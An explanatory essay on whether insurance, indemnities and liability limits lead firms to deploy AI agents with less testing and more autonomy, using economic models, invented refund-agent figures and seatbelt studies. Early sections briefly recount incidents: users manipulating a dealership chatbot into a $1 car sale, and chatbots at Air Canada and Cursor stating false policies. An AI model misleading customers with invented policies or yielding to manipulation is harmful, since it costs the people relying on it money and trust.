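# Does protecting AI deployers from losses lead them to deploy unsafe agents faster?

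## What a deployer can lose, and who else can be made to pay

Moral hazard is the tendency of people and firms to take less care when someone else will pay part of the cost of an accident. Insurers and economists have argued about it for well over a century, in fire, car and health insurance and in banking. The argument now extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as moving money or changing code, with limited human approval. A deployer is a firm that uses an agent in its own operations or products, as distinct from the developer that built the underlying model. Deployers can insure themselves against an agent's mistakes, get promises from suppliers, limit their liability in contracts, or count on a rescue. These are all forms of risk transfer, meaning any arrangement that makes someone other than the deployer pay for part of a loss. The dispute is over how risk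 transfer affects the deployer's behaviour.

An online retailer can buy an off-the-shelf agent that decides refund requests and sends the money. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (2025), from Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, gives the example of an agent that looks up an order, processes the refund and updates the customer's record with no human involved. The payments trade publication PYMNTS reported in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) that AWS had expanded its customer service line again.

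### What the retailer stands to lose

The most obvious loss is the retailer's own money. The agent may refund goods that nobody returned, pay twice, or give in to a customer who manipulates it with prompts. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) collects early incidents, including one from December 2023 in which users got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree to sell a car worth about $70,000 for $1. The dealership could switch that chatbot off and add better safeguards, but an agent with authority to make payments might already have sent the money, which can't always be recovered. A Fortune article on experts' worries about autonomous agents mentions a wire transfer that the recipient refuses to return.

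Customers can also sue. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy excluded applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people, calling it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. That is a trivial sum for an airline, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. If a thousand passengers had received the same wrong answer and suffered the same loss, the airline would have owed them C$650,880 in damages. Under UK contract law, a customer who sues for breach also has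 to sue the business, because the agent is not a party to the contract, according to *CMA publishes guidance on the use of agentic AI in consumer-facing businesses*, a note by the law firm Knights.

An agent can hurt people who are not customers. Suppose the retailer also runs a marketplace, and the agent takes refunds out of independent sellers' balances. A seller who loses a week's revenue to a wrong refund never chose to deal with the agent and had no say in how the retailer tested it.

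Deployers can also be fined. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from the UK's consumer law enforcer, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), includes a refund agent among its worked examples. The agent has to respect customers' statutory rights over faulty goods and changes of mind, as well as any longer returns period the retailer has promised, and someone with suitable experience should regularly review its exchanges with customers. A business that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and possibly an order to compensate those affected. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, another law firm's note, gives the ceiling as £300,000 or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher. Fines in practice may be much lower. In its first decision under these powers, which did not involve AI, the CMA fined the AA, the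 British motoring organisation, £4.2 million for misleading pricing and required it to give refunds, according to Travers Smith's *Consumer Law* (2026).

The last loss is reputation, and for some firms it will be the largest. In April 2025 the customer service chatbot of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, told users about a policy that did not exist, limiting each subscription to one device. Haykel reports that subscribers cancelled in large numbers, and that the chief executive apologised publicly and issued refunds.

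### Who else can pay

Insurance is the most familiar channel. The retailer pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay certain losses up to a limit. The retailer still pays part of a covered loss, called the retention, through a deductible or a fixed share. If the retailer must pay the first C$25,000 and a tenth of everything above it, the thousand-passenger loss of C$650,880 costs the retailer about C$87,600 and the insurer the rest. The retailer also pays anything over the limit. Some liability policies count the cost of defending a lawsuit toward the same limit, so a long case leaves less to pay the claimants, as the memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* points out for AI cases. Premiums may rise at the next renewal. The law in many places restricts insuring fines, and some insurers now exclude AI losses altogether.

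Damage to reputation is even harder to insure. An insurer can pay for a publicity campaign or generous settlements, but it cannot bring back lost customers, and nobody can say with much confidence how many left because of the agent. This uninsurable loss still gives a firm a reason to be careful when its other losses are fully covered. According to the same memo, however, a firm can market its insurance policy as evidence of safety, in which case the cover protects the firm's reputation without the firm having done anything to earn it.

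A vendor can protect the retailer with an indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse specified losses, or a warranty, which is a promise that the product will perform in a certain way. If the product does not perform as warranted, the retailer can claim damages. In either case the customer still claims against the retailer, because the CMA holds a business responsible for its agent even when another company designed or supplied it. The retailer then tries to recover from the vendor, and how much it recovers depends on the contract. The blog post *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an insurance-industry report that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. The sourcing is thin, but if the report is right, a retailer that pays its vendor C$4,000 a month can recover at most C$48,000 of the C$650,880.

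Some firms try to leave the loss with the person who suffers it. Major US banks have begun telling customers that they may have to bear the cost of mistakes by AI agents (Michelle, 2026, *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*). A retailer could try something similar in its terms and conditions. But consumer statutes override many such clauses, and a firm has to be able to prove the clause it relies on. In the Moffatt case, Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff without producing the relevant part, and the defence failed. A legislature can also limit liability by statute. Haykel discusses a version in which developers or deployers gain immunity in exchange for outside audits and public disclosures. Whether the protection comes from a contract or a statute, the deployer still bears its own direct losses and the damage to its reputation.

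Bankruptcy can shift a deployer's losses to others without any agreement. Shareholders of a limited company can lose only what they invested. If a company with C$200,000 in assets owes its customers C$650,880, it cannot pay about two thirds of the debt, and the customers absorb the difference. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause, and so bears only part of the liability. The firm still has reason to avoid bankruptcy, but once a loss is large enough to bankrupt it, a loss ten times larger costs the owners nothing more.

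A government rescue is the least certain of these protections, because no contract promises it. Few people would expect the state to save an online shop, but a large bank whose payment agents caused widespread failures might reasonably hope for help. That hope alone can affect decisions the bank makes years before anything goes wrong. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for the way a possible bailout limits what a firm can lose. Depending on the terms of the rescue, the owners may still lose their stake and the managers their jobs.

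These channels differ in how well the party that pays can check the agent beforehand, and that difference will matter more than their size. An insurer that expects to pay for the refund agent's errors has a reason to ask how the retailer tested the agent, and can refuse cover or charge more if the answers are poor. A vendor has some of the same incentive and knows the product better. Customers, unpaid creditors and taxpayers also end up paying, but they have no comparable chance to inspect the agent, and the retailer pays them no premium for carrying the risk.

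### The terms of the argument

*Ex ante moral hazard* is a fall in precaution before an accident because someone else will pay part of the loss. For example, a retailer that buys insurance might then test its refund agent on fifty sample requests when it would otherwise have tested five thousand. The memo on mandatory insurance predicts that the effect in AI would include shallower evaluations, attack testing that covers only the obvious tricks, and poor provision for logging and undoing what the system did. It also predicts a shift towards controls that are easy to show an outsider but less connected to the actual danger. The term "ex ante" excludes what insured firms do after an accident, such as paying for more lavish settlements than the victims need.

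*Risk compensation* is riskier behaviour by people who feel better protected, whether or not money is involved. For example, a supervisor might raise the refund agent's payment limit because a new fraud filter checks its payments, even though no insurer has promised to cover losses. Much of the evidence people cite in the moral hazard debate, such as evidence on seatbelts and helmets, is actually about risk compensation.

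The *care level* is how much precaution someone takes each time they do an activity, and the *activity level* is how much of the activity they do. In Trout's driving example, care is caution per mile and activity is the number of miles driven. For the retailer, care is how thoroughly it tests the agent and reviews its decisions, and activity is how many agents it runs, how many refunds they handle and how much they may do alone.

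*Adverse selection* is the tendency of riskier buyers to want more cover. A retailer whose agent has already misfired twice will want a policy more than one whose agent has worked properly. Insured retailers would therefore have more accidents than uninsured ones even if cover had not changed any decisions, so comparing the two groups cannot establish moral hazard. Careful firms may also go without cover if insurers cannot tell them from careless ones and charge everyone the same price.

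### Three claims and a baseline

The worry about protected deployers contains three claims, each of which can be true without the others. The first is that protection leads the retailer to use agents sooner and for more tasks, starting with refunds and then adding supplier payments. The second is that the retailer gives its agents more autonomy, for example by requiring a clerk's approval only for refunds above C$1,000 instead of C$100, or not at all. The third is that the retailer tests less before launch and after each change to the underlying model.

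Insurance could affect how many agents companies deploy, how much care they take and how much autonomy they give the agents, without moving all three in the same direction. A cautious retailer that would not have deployed an agent without insurance may buy a policy, test thoroughly because the insurer asks for the results, and go ahead, so deployment rises and care does not fall. Another may keep the same agent with the same payment limit but stop retesting it when the vendor updates the model. An insurer might insist on a low payment limit, so that the number of agents rises while each one has less autonomy. Autonomy does not fit neatly under either activity or care, since a clerk's approval is itself a precaution, and the CMA asks for a human in the loop for that reason.

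An agent is unsafe, as the term is used here, if it causes more expected harm to others than it would after adequate testing, which means testing until another round would cost more than the harm it prevented. Trout uses essentially this standard, efficient care, as an ideal benchmark. An agent that gives too many refunds from the retailer's own account is therefore a bad investment but not unsafe, while one that wrongly refuses customers or drains the sellers' balances may be unsafe. Deploying a well-tested agent more widely is not unsafe in itself, even though two such agents will make more mistakes than one, and it may reduce harm if the clerks they replace made more errors.

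The effect of protection should be judged against what the same firm would do unprotected, not against what a perfectly careful firm would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after adequate testing the agent would wrongly refuse 10 customers in every 10,000, and that the retailer, with no protection, would test only enough to get the figure down to 40. If the retailer buys cover from an insurer that doesn't check its testing, the figure might be 60. If the insurer requires a proper trial before launch, it might be 25. The agent is unsafe at 25, 40 and 60, but protection has made it less safe only at 60. At 25, it is safer than it would have been without insurance.

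There is plenty of evidence that organisations are rushing to deploy agents. *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, cites a survey by the firm Monte Carlo in which 64% of enterprise leaders and engineers said that their organisations had deployed agents before feeling fully prepared. The survey doesn't show whether insurance or any other protection contributed, because competition, enthusiasm or overconfidence would be enough to explain the result.

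People have opposite expectations about how protection changes this. Some expect a deployer that no longer pays for its agent's mistakes to field more agents and to supervise and test them less, so that other people get hurt. Others expect an insurer that has to pay for those mistakes to use its prices, inspections and conditions to make the deployer more careful than it would be on its own. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a professional interest in the answer, treats both as real forces acting on the same firm. Trout uses the term *net regulatory effect* for a fall in harm that remains after subtracting the moral hazard that the insurance created. Hardly anyone denies that insurance sometimes has this effect, but people disagree about how often, how strongly and under what conditions.

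## How cover changes the decision to test an agent and let it act alone

The same calculation can produce either expectation, depending on how the insurer sets its price. A *flat premium* stays the same however much care the policyholder takes, while a *risk-based premium* falls as the policyholder takes more care. Steven Shavell's *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979) compares insurers that can observe a policyholder's care with insurers that cannot, and his *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) applies the comparison to legal liability.

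As the deployer, the retailer chooses a level of testing, t, and a level of autonomy for its agent, a. More testing costs money, and more autonomy saves money because fewer clerks check refunds. These choices determine the yearly chance, p(a,t), of a loss of size L. The chance falls with testing and rises with autonomy. An uninsured retailer bears an expected loss of p(a,t) × L, so it looks for the combination that minimizes the total of testing costs, wages and expected loss. It keeps adding tests until the last dollar of testing lowers the expected loss by one dollar.

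If an insurer covers a share, s, of any loss, the retailer keeps (1−s) × L and pays a premium. A flat premium is the same whether or not the retailer tests, so it doesn't affect the decision. With 70% cover, each dollar spent on testing must prevent $3.33 of expected loss for the retailer to break even. The retailer will also accept up to $3.33 of extra expected loss for each dollar it saves by giving the agent more autonomy.

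A risk-based premium that matches the insurer's expected claims equals s × p(a,t) × L. The premium and the expected loss the retailer still pays itself add up to p(a,t) × L, the same as without cover. The retailer therefore regains its full incentive to reduce the expected loss, even if the policy covers the entire loss.

All of this assumes that the retailer is not judgment-proof.

### Testing

The figures in this example are invented. A retailer larger than the one in the earlier examples faces an 8% chance each year that a fault in its refund agent drains the balances of the independent sellers on its site. The retailer would then owe them US$10 million. A testing programme that costs US$200,000 a year cuts the chance to 3%.

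Without insurance, the retailer tests its agent, because a $200,000 testing programme lowers its expected loss from $800,000 a year to $300,000. With 70% cover at a flat premium, the retailer would pay only $3 million of the $10 million loss. Testing would then save it $150,000 a year, less than the programme costs, so it stops testing. The sellers' chance of losing their balances goes back up to 8%.

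The retailer stops testing abruptly once cover passes 60%, where its 40% share of the $500,000 gain from testing equals the $200,000 testing bill. Testing is worth $205,000 to the retailer at 59% cover but only $195,000 at 61%. Those two extra points of cover raise the insurer's expected claims from $177,000 a year to $488,000. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1988) derives this pattern for policyholders who choose among separate levels of effort. Under its simplest assumptions, people choose high effort when they have little cover and drop to lower levels, one after another, as cover grows. If effort can vary smoothly, it declines smoothly until it reaches zero at some level of cover. A real retailer has many tests to choose from, so it might keep a cheap trial before launch and drop the expensive monthly attempts to trick the agent.

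A deductible that sounds large can still give a retailer little reason to test. If the policy pays everything above the first $100,000, testing saves the retailer 5% of $100,000, or $5,000 a year. The deductible would have to exceed $4 million for the $200,000 testing programme to be worthwhile for the retailer.

Even if this year's premium is flat, a claim can raise later premiums. If a claim would add $1 million in total to the retailer's future premiums, cutting the chance of a claim by five percentage points is worth another $50,000, just enough to make the retailer with 70% cover indifferent between testing and not testing. An insurer could add that $1 million in about three years by charging a retailer it now believes to be careless a premium that fully reflects the carelessness. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, find that renewals restore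 incentives in this way only if insurers also learn something lasting about the customer. If policyholders differed only in this year's effort, an accident would not help predict next year's risk, and a competitive insurer would have no reason to charge more after one. Learning something lasting is harder with agents, since a retailer that has replaced the underlying model since the accident can argue that the old claim is out of date.

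### Letting the agent act alone

Suppose the retailer has tested its agent and is deciding whether to stop having clerks approve refunds. This would save $600,000 a year but raise the chance of the $10 million loss from 3% to 10%, adding $700,000 to the expected loss. An uninsured retailer would keep the clerks because the added loss exceeds the savings. With 70% cover at a flat premium, the extra risk costs the retailer only $210,000, so it lets the agent act alone and expects to come out $390,000 ahead. If the insurer instead raises the premium by $490,000 to match the added risk, the retailer again faces the full $700,000 and keeps the clerks.

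It takes much less cover to make the retailer drop human approval than to make it stop testing. Even without insurance, the clerks save the retailer barely more than their wages, so flat-premium cover of about 14% is enough to make dropping them worthwhile, compared with 60% for testing. The size of that gap comes from the invented figures, but cover will generally remove the incentive for precautions that barely pay for themselves before it does so for those that save far more than they cost. Human approval is likely to be in the first group because its cost grows with every refund the agent handles.

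A deployer can usually let an agent act alone on some runs and have a person review others. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) derive a rule that a person should step in whenever doing so costs less than the expected claim it avoids. They tested it on 1,000 recorded runs of coding agents, estimating dollar losses with fixed rules because no claims data exist. Their method limited the worst losses as well as a comparison method did, while sending 18.8% of runs to review instead of 51.3%.

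Suppose the retailer could have clerks check only the riskiest fifth of refunds, at $120,000 a year, and that this held the chance of a loss to 4%. An uninsured retailer would prefer this to full approval. A retailer with 70% cover at a flat premium would drop full approval but keep the partial check, because ending the partial check would save $120,000 and add $180,000 to its own expected loss.

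Xu and colleagues also warn that insured users may move their agents into higher-stakes work, which increases the loss L as well as p. A retailer that would never let an uninsured agent pay suppliers might allow it under a flat premium, and its loss could rise from $10 million to $20 million.

### When the insurer expects carelessness

An insurer that cannot see whether the retailer tests can still work out that the retailer won't test if it has 70% cover. The insurer therefore expects an 8% chance of paying $7 million, and charges a flat premium of $560,000. The retailer expects to pay another $240,000 in uninsured losses, so the agent's risk costs it $800,000 a year. If it had tested and gone without insurance, the cost would have been $500,000.

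An insurer that cannot monitor its customers, but sets premiums that correctly reflect their carelessness, makes agents more expensive to run. A retailer that can refuse such a policy will refuse it or buy less cover, and its behaviour won't change much. If the retailer has to buy the policy, perhaps because its sellers insist on it, agents worth between $500,000 and $800,000 a year are no longer worth running. The retailer would still deploy agents worth more than that without testing them, so there would be fewer agents, but each would be more dangerous.

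Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) reaches the same conclusion for negligence, where the law holds people liable only if they failed to take due care. In his example, a person can spend $1,000 on a precaution or face a 10% chance of owing $100,000 for negligence. Insurance against that liability would cost $10,000, so the person takes the precaution. Shavell also considers compulsory full cover where insurers cannot observe care. Policyholders then take no care, but they do less of the risky activity because their premiums reflect the expected harm.

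This works only if the premium rises with the amount of activity. Shavell thinks insurers can usually manage that, because miles driven or gallons of oil shipped are easier to measure than caution. For the retailer, the equivalent would be the number and value of refunds its agent handles. A policy that charges the same for ten thousand refunds as for a million gives the retailer no reason to limit the number. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that flat-rate pricing of AI services encourages risk that nobody has paid for, and that sellers should charge for each use, plus a liability premium that increases with how hard the work is to verify.

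Protection can cause a surge of careless deployment only if somebody carries the risk for less than it costs. Suppose the insurer wrongly assumes the retailer is testing and charges $210,000, which is 70% of $300,000. The retailer skips the tests, and its total cost falls to $450,000. It now deploys an untested agent worth $470,000 a year, which it would have turned down without insurance. The risk actually costs $800,000 a year, and the insurer loses $350,000 a year on average.

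The retailer may also get protection for free. Its terms and conditions may leave losses with the sellers, it may expect a rescue, or an older policy may cover the agent even though the insurer never charged for that risk. If others bear 70% of the loss without charging the retailer, the agent's risk costs the retailer $240,000 a year, and any agent worth more than that looks attractive.

The table shows the retailer's expected yearly costs in thousands of dollars. The last column is the testing cost plus the expected loss, whoever pays them.

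| Arrangement | Does the retailer test? | Premium | Testing | Retailer's own share of losses | Total for the retailer | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | Yes | 0 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| 70% cover, premium depends on testing | Yes | 210 | 200 | 90 | 500 | 500 |
| 70% cover, insurer expects no testing | No | 560 | 0 | 240 | 800 | 800 |
| 70% cover, insurer wrongly expects testing | No | 210 | 0 | 240 | 450 | 800 |
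| 70% of the loss falls on others at no charge | No | 0 | 0 | 240 | 240 | 800 |

An insurer should eventually notice that a policy is losing money, but this can take a long time when losses are rare. A retailer with an 8% chance of a loss each year has about a 66% chance of going five years without one. If that happens, the policy will look profitable for all five years.

A premium can also be right on average but too low for the riskiest customers. Suppose an insurer covers ten such retailers, nine of which test, and breaks even at a premium of $245,000 each. The careless retailer pays $485,000 in all, less than the $500,000 it would cost to test and go uninsured. The nine careful ones pay $535,000, so they would do better to drop their cover or stop testing too. Either way, the insurer's average claim rises, and the premium has to rise with it. Xu and colleagues simulated a market in which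 insurers set prices by product, regardless of what the customer used it for. Customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 for each task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left, and the price rose towards the cost of covering the high-risk ones. This kind of underpricing can correct itself, but careless firms benefit until it does.

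Some evidence suggests that insurers could be making the mistake in the fourth row. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, believed that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different questions and different people, so they can't establish that any premium is too low, but they make it plausible that an insurer would charge a careless firm the same premium as a careful one.

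### How well-priced cover can put more agents to work

If the retailer cares only about its average costs, it gains nothing from correctly priced cover. In the table, its average cost is $500,000 both without cover and with a risk-based policy. Economists call such a firm risk-neutral, and Trout mostly ignores other kinds of firm on the grounds that firms are typically risk-neutral. That is a reasonable assumption for a huge company with many shareholders who each hold many other investments. It is less convincing for a mid-sized retailer, which might breach the terms of a bank loan or cancel a new warehouse if it suddenly had to find $10 million.

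Suppose that carrying the whole risk of a tested agent costs the retailer another $200,000 a year on top of the expected loss, because it has to keep cash in reserve and pay more to borrow. An uninsured agent then costs $700,000 a year, including testing and expected losses, so the retailer turns down one worth $600,000. An insurer offers 70% cover if the retailer can show its test results. It charges $262,500, which is its expected claims plus a quarter for expenses and profit. The retailer also pays $200,000 for testing and expects to pay $90,000 in losses. If the cost of carrying risk grows with the square of the amount at stake, a common approximation, keeping 30% of the loss leaves 9% of that cost, or $18,000. The total is about $570,000, which is less than the agent is worth, so the retailer deploys it.

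So deployment can speed up while testing stays as thorough as before. The sellers face a new 3% chance of a loss, although the retailer and its insurer would compensate them.

Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, argue that fear of losses is holding firms back from using AI. They cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI because they were worried about errors, and more than 90% said they wanted insurance tailored to it. Some of those firms would plausibly speed up if they could buy cover. But a firm may also slow down because it thinks the expected loss is too high, and correctly priced insurance would not change that, because the premium would reflect the expected loss. Some firms that say they want insurance might also not buy it once they see the price.

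Parra and Winter suggest that companies often buy insurance for another reason, to get the insurer's help with managing risk. An insurer that has seen many refund agents fail may know which tests are worth running. If its advice let the retailer cut its chance of a loss to 3% for $100,000 instead of $200,000, the retailer would have more reason both to deploy agents and to test them.

A risk-based premium can make a cautious firm test more than it would without insurance. The economists Ehrlich and Becker worked this out in 1972, in an article whose equations the blog Healthcare Economist sets out. They called spending that makes a loss less likely "self-protection". Insurance weakens the incentive for such spending because it narrows the gap between a good year and a bad one, but a premium that falls as the policyholder spends more on protection strengthens it. An uninsured firm might also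 hold back on testing because, in the worst year, it would pay for both the tests and the loss. Insurance removes most of that fear.

Ehrlich and Becker distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) summarises their result that market insurance is a substitute for self-insurance but can go together with self-protection. For the refund agent, testing is self-protection, while a low ceiling on each payment is self-insurance and does much the same job as cover. A retailer with good, well-priced cover might therefore test its agent more and raise the ceiling at the same time.

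### Why insurers leave part of the loss with the customer

An insurer that cannot check the retailer's testing can avoid both losing money and charging $560,000 by selling less cover. If the policy pays 55% of the loss, the retailer bears the rest, which makes testing worth $225,000 to it. That is more than testing costs, so the retailer tests without being inspected. The insurer can then expect a 3% chance of a loss and charge $165,000. The retailer pays $500,000 on average, as it would without insurance, but transfers more than half of its risk.

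Shavell's 2000 article gives the example of a person with $150,000 who dislikes risk and faces a 10% chance of owing $100,000. A $1,000 precaution would cut that chance to 7%. With full cover and no monitoring, the person skips the precaution and pays a $10,000 premium. With $60,000 of cover, the person takes the precaution because $40,000 is still at stake, and the premium is only $4,200. On Shavell's assumptions about how much the person dislikes risk, the partial policy is worth about $1,800 more than the full one, and even having no insurance would be slightly better than buying the full policy.

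If the insurer could watch the person for free, the premium for full cover would be $7,000, and the person would be about $210 better off than with the partial policy. An insurer that had to spend more than $210 on inspections would do better with partial cover. With a $10 million loss, much more money is at stake, but checking how a company tests its software also costs much more.

Parra and Winter prove that when the insurer cannot observe how careful the policyholder is, some cover is always worth buying, but full cover is never the best contract. The first slice of cover removes some of the policyholder's risk, and carelessness can cost the insurer almost nothing because it covers so little of the loss. When cover is nearly full, the policyholder is almost indifferent between an accident and no accident. Leaving the last slice uncovered therefore exposes the policyholder to very little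 risk, and it gives them a reason to be careful.

Parra and Winter show that if care affects only the chance of an accident, the best contract has a deductible and full cover above it. If care affects only the size of the loss, the contract should cover small losses in full and share large ones, because a policyholder who has already used up a deductible has no reason to limit the damage. Both kinds of care matter for a refund agent, since testing mostly makes a fault less likely, while a payment ceiling or a quick way to shut the agent down limits the damage. The contract would therefore probably need the retailer to pay a share of any loss, however large.

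A level of cover that preserves one precaution may not preserve another. With the 55% policy, the retailer would keep testing but would not keep the clerks, since it would save $600,000 in wages and bear only $315,000 of the $700,000 in extra expected loss. To preserve both precautions, the insurer would have to cut cover to about 14%, which few firms would find very useful. Parra and Winter list the effect of several kinds of care among the topics that still need research.

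An insurer can instead require the precaution that is easier to verify. Records show whether a clerk approved a refund, but not how good a test was, so the policy can require approval and exclude refunds that went out without it. Shavell points out that the insurer need not check beforehand. If it can establish after an accident what the policyholder did, and can refuse the claim when care fell short, the incentive to take care is as good as it would be with a premium that depended on care. This assumes that the policyholder believes the insurer would refuse the claim and that the agent's logs are complete.

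Testing is harder to specify in advance. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers run or require performance evaluations, use the scores to help set the premium, and adjust the price for the firm's safeguards. Their reason is that agents change too quickly for past claims to be a good guide. In the example, the insurer would be estimating p(a,t) directly, and a retailer that stopped testing could expect to pay up to $350,000 a year more for its 70% cover. But if the retailer could improve its score without making the agent less likely to drain the sellers' balances, the premium would reward it for doing so.

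Insurers sometimes sell nearly full cover to customers whose care they find hard to judge. Danzon (1985), in *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice*, observed that American doctors typically had virtually complete malpractice insurance, contrary to the standard prediction. She attributes this to the insurer's role in running the doctor's legal defence. If the doctor pays part of any award, the insurer has less to lose in court and so less reason to fight the claim. A deployer that buys cover mainly against lawsuits by customers might reasonably want its insurer to have the whole award at stake for the same reason. In that case, only the premium and the conditions of the policy would give the deployer a financial reason to keep testing.

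## Whether people who feel safer take more risks: seatbelts and helmets

The retailer in the examples so far drops a precaution as soon as it costs more than it saves, but real people may not respond so readily. Since the 1970s, researchers have studied whether drivers and cyclists take more risks when equipment protects them. Most of the better studies of seatbelts and helmets found little or no extra risk-taking, but racing drivers and taxi drivers with better brakes did take more risks.

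### Peltzman's prediction

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to fit seatbelts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers would offset some of the added safety by driving more dangerously. The literature review *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) explains the reasoning. Drivers want to survive, but they also want what Peltzman called driving intensity, meaning speed, thrills and less effort, which raises their chance of death. Equipment that makes crashes easier to survive reduces this added risk, so drivers choose more intensity, much as the retailer with 70% cover chooses more autonomy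 for its agent.

Researchers can test this argument by looking at deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, whom seatbelts don't protect. These deaths should rise if drivers drive worse when belted and stay the same if they don't. Deaths inside cars are harder to interpret because belts reduce them while worse driving increases them.

Peltzman used US data from 1947 to 1972 to compare deaths after the new rules with a projection from earlier years, and concluded that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). Peltzman also found that deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, and that accidents damaging property had become more common. Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) makes the milder claim that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

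Critics soon disputed Peltzman's statistics. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reports that his equations, when reconstructed, were too unstable to support predictions. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran the basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting behaviour. Vrolix also describes a 1984 study by Crandall and Graham, who extended the data to 1981 and found some extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to offset the lives saved inside cars.

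### Partial offset, full offset and risk homeostasis

Peltzman's theory allows for any amount of compensation. The invented figures below are for a region where 700 car occupants and 100 pedestrians and cyclists die each year. Everyone then starts wearing a seatbelt, which halves an occupant's chance of dying in a crash. Deaths are assumed to rise in proportion to crashes.

| What drivers do | Deaths in cars | Deaths of pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
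|---|---|---|---|
| Drive without belts | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Wear belts and drive as before | 350 | 100 | 450 |
| Wear belts and crash 20% more often (partial offset) | 420 | 120 | 540 |
| Wear belts and crash 78% more often (full offset) | 622 | 178 | 800 |

The psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of *risk homeostasis* predicts something close to the last row. Wilde argued that people constantly compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and change their behaviour until the two match. A safety device would have no lasting effect on the accident rate unless it changed how much risk people accept. Vrolix gives the standard example, Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply while drivers felt unsafe, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. This is good evidence that nervous drivers take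 more care, but it doesn't establish that people aim for a fixed level of risk. Wilde's critics add that the theory gives no way to measure the level people are aiming for.

The effect on pedestrians and cyclists is the most relevant one for AI deployers, because an agent is unsafe only if it harms other people. Pedestrians and cyclists are worse off even when riskier driving offsets only part of the seatbelt's benefit and total deaths fall. Similarly, the independent sellers were exposed to more risk when the retailer bought insurance at a flat premium and stopped testing.

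### Seatbelt laws

Some early studies of seatbelt laws found the pattern Peltzman predicted. In Britain, which made belts compulsory in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by about 8% among pedestrians and 13% among cyclists. They were cautious about the cause, because the effect of a single law in one country can't be separated from whatever else changed at the time. Evans and Graham compared US states from 1975 to 1987 and found about 8% fewer occupant deaths. In states with weaker enforcement, they also found 8.7% more deaths among pedestrians and 14.3% more among cyclists. Vrolix summarises both studies.

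*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used better data, covering all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. All of them except New Hampshire adopted seatbelt laws during those years, at different times. The data also included how many people wore belts, mostly from roadside counts. Police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt under a *primary* law, but under a *secondary* law they can fine the driver only after stopping the car for something else. Primary laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and secondary laws by about 11.

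Comparing places with high and low belt use is misleading because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, just as riskier buyers want more insurance. When Cohen and Einav made this comparison, more belt use went with more deaths, both inside and outside cars. They think this bias explains why some earlier researchers, including Garbacz in later work, found support for Peltzman. When they compared each state with itself over time, more belt use went with fewer occupant deaths. The estimated benefit for occupants grew when they looked only at changes in belt use produced by the laws, whose timing they considered largely unrelated to accident trends.

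Primary seatbelt laws were associated with a 5.9% lower death rate among vehicle occupants, and secondary laws with a 4.0% lower rate. Belt use had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside cars. Cohen and Einav also checked accident counts from 17 states over six years and again found no significant effect, though police records of minor accidents are unreliable.

When Cohen and Einav measured proportional changes in the death rate, by taking logarithms, primary laws were associated with a rise of about 9% in deaths outside cars. The rise held in different subsets of the data, and they called it a puzzle. They doubted that belts were responsible, because the rise disappeared when they measured absolute changes and because belt use itself did not predict more deaths. Even if belts did cause the rise, the laws would still have saved lives overall. With about 35,000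 occupant deaths and 5,000 other road deaths a year, a 5.9% fall among occupants would prevent about 2,100 deaths, while a 9% rise among everyone else would add about 450.

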